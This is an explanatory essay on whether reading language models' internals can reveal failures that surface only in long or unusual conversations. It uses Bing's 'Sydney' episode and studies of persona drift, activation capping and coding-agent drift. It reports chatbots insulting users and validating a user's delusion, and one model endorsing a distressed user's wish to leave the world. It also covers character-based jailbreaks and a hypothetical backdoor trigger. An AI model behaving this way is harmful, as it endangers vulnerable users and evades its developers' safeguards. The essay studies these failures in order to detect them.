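# Can inspecting a language model's internals reveal failures that appear only in long or unusual conversations?

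## Sydney, and what it means to look inside a model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies that build chatbots on these models test them before release, mostly by holding conversations with them and reading the replies. Interpretability researchers instead study the numbers inside the model that produce its output, hoping to find problems that have not yet appeared in the replies. This would be most useful for failures that testers never provoke, because there is no bad reply to read. A well-known failure of roughly this kind came from a search engine.

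### Bing Chat in February 2023

In early February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new Bing with a chatbot built in. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, which Microsoft later identified as GPT-4 in *The new Bing* (2023), a document on the product's safety work. Within days users were posting strange replies. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023) describes a user who asked for showings of the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The chatbot's replies insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the user was "unreasonable and stubborn". A conversation with the technology columnist Kevin Roose reached the front page of the New York Times. Mollman (2023) summarised it for Fortune in *You are irrelevant and doomed*. The replies gave the chatbot's name as Sydney, expressed a wish to escape the search engine, declared love for Roose, and claimed that he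 was "not happily married".

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of the preview, Microsoft reported that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its designed tone. The company suggested that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model at times took on the tone of the person writing to it. Microsoft thought most users would never run into the problem because it took a lot of prompting. Some people were also using the chat for social entertainment, in a few cases for two hours, which Microsoft "didn't fully envision".

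On Friday 17 February, Microsoft capped sessions at five turns, a turn being one question and one reply, with 50 turns a day. According to its *The new Bing & Edge* update on chat limits, the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A spokesperson told Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Whether or not Microsoft counted replies as messages, these figures imply that between 1% and 10% of sessions had 15 or more questions. If 1% of conversations reach 50 messages, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. Bad behaviour was presumably rarer than long conversations, but Microsoft gave no figure for it.

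Within a week the company had raised the cap to six turns. Microsoft's post on the change, *The new Bing and Edge*, described long and intricate sessions as something internal testing would not typically find. Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of search and AI, wrote in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* that his team had learned more from two weeks of real users than from several months in the lab. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

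### The complaint from November 2022

Scott's claim looks too strong, because someone had apparently discovered the problem already. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney that "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot reportedly replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though Mollman noted that they closely resembled the ones from February. Microsoft has since closed the forum, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

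*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes another forum user who wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely", and a customer service representative who could not tell what the post was about. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had tweeted that Sydney ran in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

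How much the complaint proves depends on which model Gupta was talking to, and accounts differ. In February 2023 Microsoft described Sydney as an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had been testing in India since late 2020. In a 2024 New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 tests in India used an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that reports of Bing "acting strangely" had come back from the tests. A Microsoft spokesperson denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports, citing a New Yorker investigation, that Microsoft has since confirmed that they did use GPT-4. That account is second-hand and, even if correct, does not establish which model replied to Gupta.

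Still, someone could have foreseen this failure. Ordinary testing seldom or never produced it, but at least one user seems to have described it about eleven weeks before the launch, in a place where Microsoft could have read it.

### Weights, activations and context

Describing what researchers could have examined inside Bing's model requires a few terms. A model consists mainly of its **weights**, a list of numbers, billions of them in a large model. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model predicts text well. After training, the weights stay the same for every input.

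The model cuts incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which uses its weights to compute new lists from the old ones. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are the **activations**, and they differ from one input to another. Recording them is routine for anyone who can run the model on their own machines. For example, *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for building and studying chatbots, lets a researcher attach an "inspector" to a chosen layer and store the activations for every token while the chatbot is replying.

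The **context** is all the text that the model is processing at a given moment. According to Microsoft, each time a Bing user wrote something, the system sent the model the new prompt, the recent conversation history, the top search results, and a "metaprompt", standing instructions from Microsoft that users did not normally see. The conversation history grows with every turn, so by the fifteenth question the model may be working from a very different text than at the first, though its weights are the same. Whatever went wrong in a long Bing session happened because the changed context led those weights to produce different activations. Researchers call one version of this persona drift, the movement of a model away from its trained assistant character during a conversation.

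Microsoft's five-turn cap prevented long contexts, and the company told users to clear the context by clicking a broom icon. The cap itself did not change the model's weights. For any kind of misbehaviour, a model has a set of **failing inputs** on which it misbehaves in that way. The cap stopped users from reaching some of those inputs but did not shrink the set.

### Probes and feature dictionaries

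A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property of the input or of the model's behaviour from the activations. Take a toy model with three activations per token at the layer of interest, where a real model has thousands. A researcher wants to detect hostility, so she runs the model on a batch of hostile replies and a batch of polite ones and averages the activations for each. Suppose the hostile average is (2, 0, 1) and the polite average is (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −1, 0), and these become the probe's coefficients. To score an input, the probe multiplies each activation by its coefficient and adds up the results. The hostile average scores 4 and the polite average scores −1, so the researcher sets the threshold halfway between them, at 1.5. Now a new reply comes in with activations (1.5, 0.5, 3):

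score = (2 × 1.5) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0 × 3) = 2.5

The score is above 1.5, and the probe flags the reply. Another reply, with activations (0.5, 1, 3), scores 0 and passes.

Researchers fit the coefficients in several ways, and one is close to this subtraction. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI character, describes how Chen and colleagues obtain what they call persona vectors. They get the model to show contrasting behaviour on a trait such as sycophancy, compare the activations, and keep the difference as a direction. How strongly the activations point in that direction helps predict whether the trait is about to appear.

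The toy example also has a weakness that real probes share. The probe's third coefficient is zero because the hostile and polite examples did not differ in the third activation. If a new kind of misbehaviour changed only that activation, the probe would miss it, however large the change.

Researchers must choose a property before they can train a probe for it, but they can build a **feature dictionary** without choosing one. The dictionary is a list of directions in activation space, learned from data, each meant to represent one concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild the model's activations by adding up only a few directions from a long list. In the toy model, it might rebuild activations of (2, 0, 3) as two times (1, 0, 0) plus three times (0, 0, 1). Researchers then collect the texts on which each direction is strong and try to name it, for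 instance "apology" or "fictional villain", though some directions are hard to name. *Many Are My Names* (2026) applies the technique to Gemma and Llama, two families of models with downloadable weights, to look for features that separate the default assistant from roleplay characters that a user assigns.

A dictionary can thus pick out things that nobody asked about, but it learns them from the activations produced by whatever texts the researchers ran through the model.

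### Before release, in use, and without any input

Here, "inspecting" means reading a model's internals before release, and "monitoring" means reading them while the product is in use. When inspecting, the developer chooses the inputs, has time to study the results, and harms nobody if the model misbehaves. Monitoring covers what users actually type, including things no tester thought of, but by the time a detector flags a failure, a real person is already in the conversation.

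Microsoft tested Bing before release and monitored it in use, working on text rather than activations in both cases, as far as its published account goes. Its work on GPT-4 began in late summer 2022 with red teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and further rounds on the Bing chatbot followed before the preview opened. Microsoft also simulated conversations. Its experts wrote templates for exchanges that might lead to harmful content, a second chatbot played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. The document describing this dates from April 2023, and it is unclear from it how much of this system existed in February. Microsoft acknowledged that users would have "millions of different kinds of conversations" with the product. A template covers only the kinds its writer had in mind. In live use, classifiers flagged harmful text in users' prompts or the chatbot's replies,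 and the system could then withhold the reply or change the subject.

Adding probes to the pre-release tests would have given Microsoft more information about each test conversation, but it would not have added any conversations. If every test chat ended after four polite turns, the probes would have measured activations only from those turns. Coverage, meaning how much of the range of inputs a model may receive is represented in the tests, is therefore as much of a problem for probes as for people reading transcripts. If someone at Microsoft had fed Gupta's exchange back into the model, a hostility probe would have had something to detect, and so would anyone reading the reply.

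Weights, by contrast, can be studied without any input. The weights that produced the Sydney replies existed before Roose typed his first question. If researchers could tell from them how the model would behave in a long, heated conversation, they would not need to hold one. But a single weight means almost nothing by itself, and what billions of them do jointly depends on the input. Reading weights therefore requires its own methods, which are less mature than probes.

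### Nobody seems to have looked inside Sydney

There appears to be no published interpretability study of the Bing model. Few people could have done one, since only a select few teams at Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's models, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Lokmat Times. Milička and Bednářová (2026) point out in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* that the model versions behind Sydney are no longer available and probably never were available through OpenAI's public interface. They gave Bing's original metaprompt to a range of other models to see what persona would result. They note that the prompt does not bring back the original Sydney even on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions that are still available, so the prompt alone was evidently not enough to produce that persona.

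Scholars have studied Sydney's text rather than the model's internals. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024), for example, is a linguistic analysis of the repetitions and parallel phrases in the Roose transcript. Microsoft attributed the behavior to confusion and mirrored tone, while Milička and Bednářová suspect a long and strange metaprompt, imperfect training and a badly chosen method of picking each next word. These explanations may all be partly right, but nobody has tested them against the model's internals. Sydney can illustrate the problem, but it doesn't show whether any method of looking inside a model would have caught it.

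The question is whether reading a model's activations or weights can reveal a failure that appears only in long or unusual conversations, before anyone has had such a conversation. Where it can't, possible substitutes for the missing conversation are monitoring real ones as they happen, reading the weights directly, or choosing test inputs better.

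## What changes inside a model during a long conversation

A model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so if its replies get worse, the cause lies in the context. But failures that depend on context can have little else in common. A test that finds one kind may be useless for finding another, so it helps to separate four kinds.

### Four kinds of context-dependent failure

A **rare failure** is one that happens occasionally in ordinary conversations. The Bing user who asked for film times and ended up in an argument about the year seems to have run into one. If one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong like this, a developer who tests 10,000 random conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the failure, but will eventually find it by testing more.

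A **triggered failure** occurs only when the input contains one exact pattern. Suppose someone trains a customer-service model to approve every refund request that mentions a blue heron. Researchers call this a backdoor. The model behaves normally until the phrase appears, so a tester could run a million ordinary conversations, or long or angry ones, without seeing the failure, even though one short message with the phrase would trigger it.

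A **cumulative failure** builds up over turns. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation about AI consciousness with Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba. At first the model hedged about whether it was aware of anything, and the user kept objecting. By the time the user mentioned that family members were worried, the model had stopped hedging, and in one reply it told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." The opening turns gave little reason to expect that reply.

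A **provoked failure** happens only when a user is trying to cause it. In another conversation that Lu and colleagues describe, the user's opening message told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and the model then answered a series of unethical requests. Researchers call such a message a jailbreak. When one wording stops working, hostile users look for another.

Cumulative, provoked and rare failures overlap. Someone who slowly escalates over a long chat, a pattern that Lu and colleagues also saw, is provoking a cumulative failure. Much of what Microsoft described in February 2023 best fits this pattern, since it took long sessions and a lot of prompting. But the film enthusiast was only asking for showtimes, and Deepa Gupta's remark about another robot was not much of a provocation. Nobody has reported exactly what triggered Sydney's failures. They look mostly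 cumulative, often provoked and occasionally just rare, but these proportions are a guess because Microsoft gave no failure rates by turn.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of three models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen 3 32B, Google's Gemma 2 27B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The number before the "B" is roughly how many billion weights the model has. To measure how far a model had moved from its usual assistant character, they needed a map of the other characters it could play.

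With help from another model, they drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. For each role they generated five system prompts, the kind of standing instruction that Microsoft called a metaprompt. They put the same 240 questions to the model under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. One question asked for the model's view of people who take credit for others' work, which an acerbic character and a diplomatic one should answer differently. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, labelled how fully each reply took on the role, and the team dropped the replies that did not take it on. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies, at a layer in the middle of the model. This produced one point for each role, or two if the model played the role fully in some replies and only partly in others.

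Lu and colleagues then used a standard technique called principal component analysis to find the direction in which these points spread out most. In all three models, it ran from roles such as consultant, reviewer and evaluator to fantastical or bohemian ones such as ghost, bard and trickster. The model's ordinary replies, with no role assigned, were almost at the consultant extreme, but they were well inside the range on the next nine directions. The researchers got nearly identical directions when they ran the same replies through the version of Gemma from before its chat training, so the model had probably learned this arrangement of characters from the text it was first trained on.

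The axis comes from a subtraction, like the toy hostility probe in the previous section. The researchers averaged the activations of the model's default replies and subtracted the average of all the points where the model was fully playing a role, which gave a direction toward the default assistant. A reply's score is its position on this axis, calculated as it was for the probe. The higher the score, the more the activations resemble those of the default assistant rather than those of a model playing somebody else.

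To test whether this direction affects the model's replies, Lu and colleagues added multiples of it to the activations while the model was running, a technique called steering. They told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked for its name. Without steering, it gave its real name. Steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Steered further, it called itself "C-17", a coder who prays to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma also turned mystical and theatrical when steered strongly away from the assistant end. Steering toward the assistant end made all three models less likely to go along with jailbreaks that assign a harmful character.

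### Fifteen turns of therapy, philosophy and code

The researchers then tracked a model's position through simulated conversations in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each domain they invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. A second model played the user, and they repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in that role to avoid relying on one simulator's habits. The model under study received no system prompt. People read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

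In the coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range. In the therapy and philosophy conversations, they moved toward the far end of the axis and finished much lower than in the other two. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, without any jailbreak attempts.

To find out what moved the models, Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and fitted a regression to predict the model's position from the message it was answering. The regression predicted the position of the reply with an R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change in position since the previous reply with an R² of only 0.10. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end. Messages that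 pushed it to reflect on its own nature, described emotional distress, or asked for writing in a particular personal voice moved it away.

### Is it the length?

Length may matter mainly because of the messages that long conversations lead people to send. If the latest message largely determines where the reply lands, a message typed at turn 15 would have about the same effect at turn 1. But Lu and colleagues note that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far. Hardly anyone opens a chat by asking "what the air tastes like when the tokens run out". People get to a question like that through a series of replies that each made the next message a little easier to send.

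A conversation can therefore escalate a lot even if the model responds only to the latest message. If each reply matches the emotional intensity of the message before it, and each new message is 10% more intense than the reply it answers, then an intensity that starts at 1 reaches 1.1⁴, or about 1.5, by the fifth message and 1.1¹⁴, or about 3.8, by the fifteenth. Nothing accumulates inside the model in this example, so a tester who typed the fifteenth message into a fresh chat would get the same bad reply, but the tester would have to think of that message first.

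The regression doesn't prove that real models work this way, though. An embedding identifies the topic, and a therapy conversation consists of therapy messages throughout, so much of that R² could come from telling therapy apart from coding rather than from predicting what changes between turn 3 and turn 13. The low R² for the change is evidence against the simple idea that each kind of message pushes the model a fixed distance from wherever it was. It doesn't show whether the model would give the same reply to the same message early and late in a conversation.

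The length of a conversation may also cause failures by itself. A model computes each new token by dividing a fixed total of attention among the tokens already in the context, so the opening instructions may get a smaller share as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites this "attention decay" as a possible reason why models lose an assigned character. The study had four models play a student with ADHD through 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and tested several ways of keeping them in character. Repeating the full character description reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Having another model write a specific correction, based on which symptoms had faded or become exaggerated, reduced it by 87%.

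If fading instructions were the full explanation, repeating them should have worked better than it did, although each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply. In any case, attention decay can't explain the drift in the therapy and philosophy conversations, because Lu and colleagues gave those models no instructions that could fade. For the default assistant, the conversation's content seems to explain the drift better than its length.

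### From drift to harmful replies

A model that plays a pirate for a child's birthday party has moved along the axis, away from its default character, without doing anything wrong. Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether such movement is connected to harmful answers. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 roles and one of ten harmless questions, for a total of 2,750 openings. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a successful ransomware attack. The researchers paired every opening with every harmful question and counted the harmful answers.

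Harmful answers were very rare when the first reply was near the assistant end, and became more common the further away it was. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models, so distance accounted for between 15% and 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest depended on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

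This experiment is also relevant to long conversations because the same 440 questions got harmful answers at different rates depending on what came before them. So the latest message can't be all that matters. However, the questions came after an explicit instruction to play a character, which is a much more direct influence than fifteen turns of sympathetic conversation.

To counter the drift, Lu and colleagues developed **activation capping**, which stops a model's position on the axis from falling below a floor. At a chosen layer, it replaces the activations h with

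h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis (scaled to length 1), h·v is the current position and τ is the floor. When the position is above the floor, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. When it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it back up. In a toy model with three activations, let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and τ = 1.4. A token with activations (2, −1, 3) has the position 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, which is 1.0 too low. Capping adds 1.0 × v, giving (2.6, −0.2, 3), and the new position is 1.4. The third activation is unchanged, as it would be if the trouble were there.

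The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded while mapping the roles. They had to cap several layers at once to see a useful effect (layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen, and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama). On 1,100 prompts that use an assigned character as a jailbreak, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss on benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They seem to have picked the settings for their performance on these same jailbreak prompts, so this may slightly overstate the effect. Before capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

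Lu and colleagues replayed their worst conversations with capping, sending the same user messages again. In one conversation, Llama had originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping its reply acknowledged the distress and suggested that the user seek out other people. A real user would presumably have written something different after a gentler reply, so the replays probably understate how much capping would have changed the conversations.

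### Two models talking to each other

Models also played the users in the 15-turn conversations, so the simulated users may have caused some of the change. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models hold 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. In some debates a model argued with a copy of itself, and in others with a different model. The main comparison included seven models.

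Ko and Geiping analyzed the text of debates between copies of the same model, without recording activations. They converted each message into an embedding of 384 numbers, subtracted the average for the topic, and tracked each debate through the resulting space. Debates by different models started close together and then separated, each moving toward a region typical of its model whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, by analogy with physical systems that settle into the same state from many starting points. The regions remained when the researchers removed the for-and-against roles, and selected debates repeated with different random seeds ended in similar places.

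When two different models debated, they usually ended up closer together than when each talked to itself. Ko and Geiping measured the distance between the two models' final messages and compared it with the distance between their endpoints when talking to themselves. Across 17 pairs, the distance was 23.6% smaller on average after a debate. It was 68% smaller for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. Some models also moved more than others. On a scale from 0, where a model finishes where it would have when talking to itself, to 1, where it finishes where its partner would have, Claude Haiku scored 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.67. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

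An attractor is not in itself a failure, and most of these attractors were just styles of arguing, though some are stranger. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reported a "spiritual bliss" state in which more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to exchanges of symbols. Reading only the first few turns of such a conversation would not reveal how it ends. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tone, much as in the 10% example above.

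There is reason for some caution about Lu and colleagues' results, because they used simulated users. The drift they found appeared with three different simulators, so it was probably not a quirk of one, but a human partner might cause less drift, or drift in another direction. They recommend repeating the experiment with people.

### Coding sessions that run for thousands of steps

Lu and colleagues found coding conversations stable, but theirs lasted at most 15 turns. Programmers now leave coding agents to read files, run commands and fix their own errors for hours. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 real sessions of this kind from 29 people who agreed to share them. The sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the longest had 2,484 user turns.

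The researchers copied the context at some point in a session, added an unrelated question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. This left the original session unaffected, so they could repeat the test at many points. The main questions were personal ones about programming, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" or whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 is a standard assistant's cautious answer that it has no preferences. As a control, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same arrangement of turns. Drift is the difference between the two scores.

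Ding and colleagues compared 23 models from ten organisations using a single session of 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps, cut at 12 points. Seventeen of the 23 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. Among the models tested at all 12 points, drift ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B, whose answers became slightly more assistant-like, to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super. In a typical drifted answer, a model picked Python because "the feedback loop is instant", whereas the same model said it had no favourites after filler text. Questions with factual answers, such as the capital of France, showed almost no gap.

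These results are better evidence about the effect of length than the regression, because the final question stays fixed while the context varies. Filler of equal length did not have the same effect, so length alone can't explain the gap. Shuffled pieces of the real session had about the same effect as the session in order, and so did text from someone else's session. Drift also did not grow steadily. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was already +0.68 after one step, in Sonnet 4.6 it appeared between steps 5 and 25, and in Opus 4.1 it never appeared. Across all 57 sessions it was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. These runs used a fixed-size window of each session, which could have hidden an effect of total length, but a rerun with the full text gave a change of +0.01 from start to end, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.18. Compaction, in which the agent replaces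 older text with a summary to save space, did not reset the drift either, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 compactions.

The measured size of the effect depends on which model does the scoring. With Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the average drift for Claude Sonnet 5 over all the sessions was +0.165 on the three-point scale. Five judge models gave averages from −0.116 to +0.166, and their consensus was about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more on the ranking of models, and all of them placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Measurements that need no judge also showed a change. After a real session, the four older Claude models in the comparison disobeyed an instruction to output one command and nothing else more often, by 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points. Newer models often obeyed strict format instructions almost perfectly. In a September 2026 addition that covered only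 ten of the sessions, Opus 5 drifted by +1.20 and GPT-6 Astra by +0.01.

### Why coding looks stable in one study and not in the other

Ding and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found for coding, and suggest that their much longer sessions explain the difference. That is doubtful because several of the models they tested drifted within 25 steps. Other differences between the studies seem more important.

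| | Lu and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Simulated chats, up to 15 turns | Real agent sessions, up to 2,484 user turns |
| Who wrote the earlier replies | The model under study | Usually a different model |
| Message at the moment of measurement | The next coding request | A personal question, off the task |
| What they measured | Position on the Assistant Axis | A judge's score of the answer |
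| Comparison | The model's usual range | The same question after filler text |

The two studies' results probably differ in large part because they measured models responding to different kinds of messages. Lu and colleagues looked at models answering coding requests, which by their own analysis keep a model near the assistant end. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself, which is close to the kind of message that Lu and colleagues found to cause drift. When Ding and colleagues instead let models continue the coding task, the real session if anything helped, because it contained the file names and error messages the model needed. Both studies could be right, because a model can be steady while it works and still answer a question about itself differently than it would in a fresh chat.

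Who wrote the transcript may also matter. The main session came from Claude Code, so most models in the 23-model comparison were continuing a conversation that another company's model had written. Some of the apparent drift could be imitation of Claude's manner. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested drift across the full set of models in sessions that each model wrote itself.

The word "drift" also covers behaviour in the coding study that is much milder than encouraging a user's delusions. Asked who or what they were, models gave nearly the same answers after a real session as after filler, but their willingness to state preferences, such as a liking for Python, and to talk about themselves in the first person changed. Ding and colleagues say they measure style and make no claim about a hidden persona, and they warn against using their scores to rank models by safety.

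Two models appear in both studies. Llama 3.3 70B showed no drift in the coding session (−0.03), which matches its stability in the coding chats. Qwen 3 32B drifted in all 57 sessions, by +0.47 on average. Ding and colleagues also measured Qwen's position on the Assistant Axis after part of a real session, and steered its activations back toward the assistant end. The position recovered as the steering got stronger, but the answers did not improve and, if anything, the judge's scores fell slightly.

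If that result generalizes, a reading on the axis could look normal while the replies stayed off-character. But Ding and colleagues steered only at layer 32, whereas Lu and colleagues needed to cap eight later layers before capping worked on Qwen. Applying that eight-layer cap to the coding sessions would be a fairer test of whether the axis controls this kind of drift.

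## Why an activation reading speaks only for the inputs it was taken on

Lu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues could measure drift because they had conversations in which it happens. A developer inspecting a model before release has only the conversations that somebody thought to simulate or collect. Suppose she reads the activations on all of them and finds nothing wrong. There is a short argument that this tells her little about the conversations she did not run:

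1. A model's activations depend on its weights and its input together.
2. An inspection records activations on some of the possible inputs.
3. The internal sign of a failure may be absent on all of those inputs, even though the model fails on others.
4. So an inspection that finds no sign of a failure does not show that the failure is absent.

A language model's architecture makes its activations depend on both its weights and its input. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations, and they wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that rebuilds a prompt from its activations one token at a time. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ran SipIt on three small models and recovered the original prompts. An activation reading is therefore a detailed record of how the model processed one text. It is evidence about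 another text only if the model processes the two in a similar way.

An inspection can cover only some of the possible inputs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of just 20 tokens. This would not matter if every failure left some trace on ordinary inputs, so the argument depends on the claim that a failure may leave none. That claim is empirical, and it can be true of one failure and false of another in the same model.

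A developer who tests 10,000 conversations will probably miss the one-in-100,000 failure from the previous section. If the internal sign of that failure appears only in conversations that go wrong, reading activations does not improve her chances of catching it. But if a faint version of the sign appears in one conversation out of 1,000, including some that don't fail, her tests will contain about ten examples, and reading activations helps.

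A clean inspection can still be evidence that a model lacks a failure. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that her model has a certain failure. If the failure would have shown up in her readings nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would have shown up one time in twenty, the chance only falls to about 19%. She usually does not know how likely her readings were to show the failure.

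### A unit that stays at zero

An invented example makes this exact. A model contains a unit that computes

u = max(0, s − 10)

where s is the number of confrontational messages the user has sent so far. The model multiplies u by 2 and adds the result to its score for a hostile reply. It turns hostile when that score passes 5.

| Confrontational messages (s) | Unit (u) | Hostility score (2u) | Reply |
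|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Polite |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Polite |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Polite |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | Polite |
| 13 | 3 | 6 | Hostile |

In a five-turn test, s is at most 5, so the unit reads zero however rude the tester is. A second model could be identical except that it multiplies u by 0 instead of 2, so it never turns hostile. The two models would have the same activations and give the same replies on every five-turn test, so no analysis of those activations could tell them apart. Anyone who inspects the weights, though, can see whether u is multiplied by 2 or 0, along with the threshold of 10.

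The readings do contain a hint, since s climbs from 0 to 5 in an angry test. But both models keep this count of rude messages, and it looks like something a well-behaved model might need. Only in conversations with 11 or 12 rude messages can a researcher see the unit itself become active before the reply turns bad.

Real models are much harder to read than this, because nobody has labelled s. It would be a weighted sum of thousands of activations, and "the number of confrontational messages" would be a researcher's guess about what the sum tracks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) also reviews evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which works as long as few features are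 active at a time. The unit in the example might also respond to boxing commentary. It would then fire in short tests that contain boxing commentary, and a researcher who looked at those texts would label it "sport" and miss the sign of a failure because it looked harmless.

Superposition also creates connections between features that do nothing useful, which *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls interference weights. These connections make it hard to reason about what a model does in general. The three researchers studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at its reply to one specific prompt, so it is clearer but covers only that prompt.

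### Knowing the direction in advance

Researchers don't always need a failing input to know what to look for. Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis by comparing replies to short role prompts, before they ran any long conversations. A developer could do the same for other traits and have a way to measure them before a failure happened.

That is a real advantage, and it refutes the stronger claim that a detector must be trained on examples of the failure it is meant to catch. But it does not supply the readings. Researchers had to run the conversations to learn which topics would push a model along the axis, and that Qwen would drift in long coding sessions while Llama would not. In the invented example, a researcher may know exactly which number is the hostility score and still not know that the thirteenth rude message will raise it past 5.

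### Listing everything a model can represent

A more ambitious idea is to list every feature a model can represent instead of sampling its behaviour. With a complete list, researchers could check all the features, including those that no test conversation activates. Interpretability researchers call this hope **enumerative safety**.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They thought a full list of the model's features could also help with "unknown unknowns", but they did not expect the list to be enough. A model that knows about the world will have features for deception, so the useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, meaning groups of connected features that carry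 out a computation. They also said that explaining the model on a narrow range of inputs would not be enough, because claims about safety have to hold on unusual inputs too.

Because of superposition, a model's features don't each have their own neuron, so listing the neurons doesn't list the features. One remedy Elhage and colleagues considered was to recover the overlapping feature directions after training, by applying dictionary learning to activations recorded over a set of inputs. Today's feature dictionaries come from that idea. A researcher can read a finished dictionary without running the model, but its entries still depend on the texts chosen for recording the activations.

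Sharkey and colleagues report a finding by Kissane and colleagues that dictionaries learned from pretraining data, the general text on which a model first trains, usually have no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries learned from chat-formatted text do. A dictionary learned from the wrong texts can therefore miss even one of a chat model's most conspicuous behaviors. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes a milder case with clinical text. General-purpose dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 9B left errors on this text that a linear formula could partly predict, so they had missed structure that a dictionary could have represented. Dictionaries trained on clinical text captured more of it.

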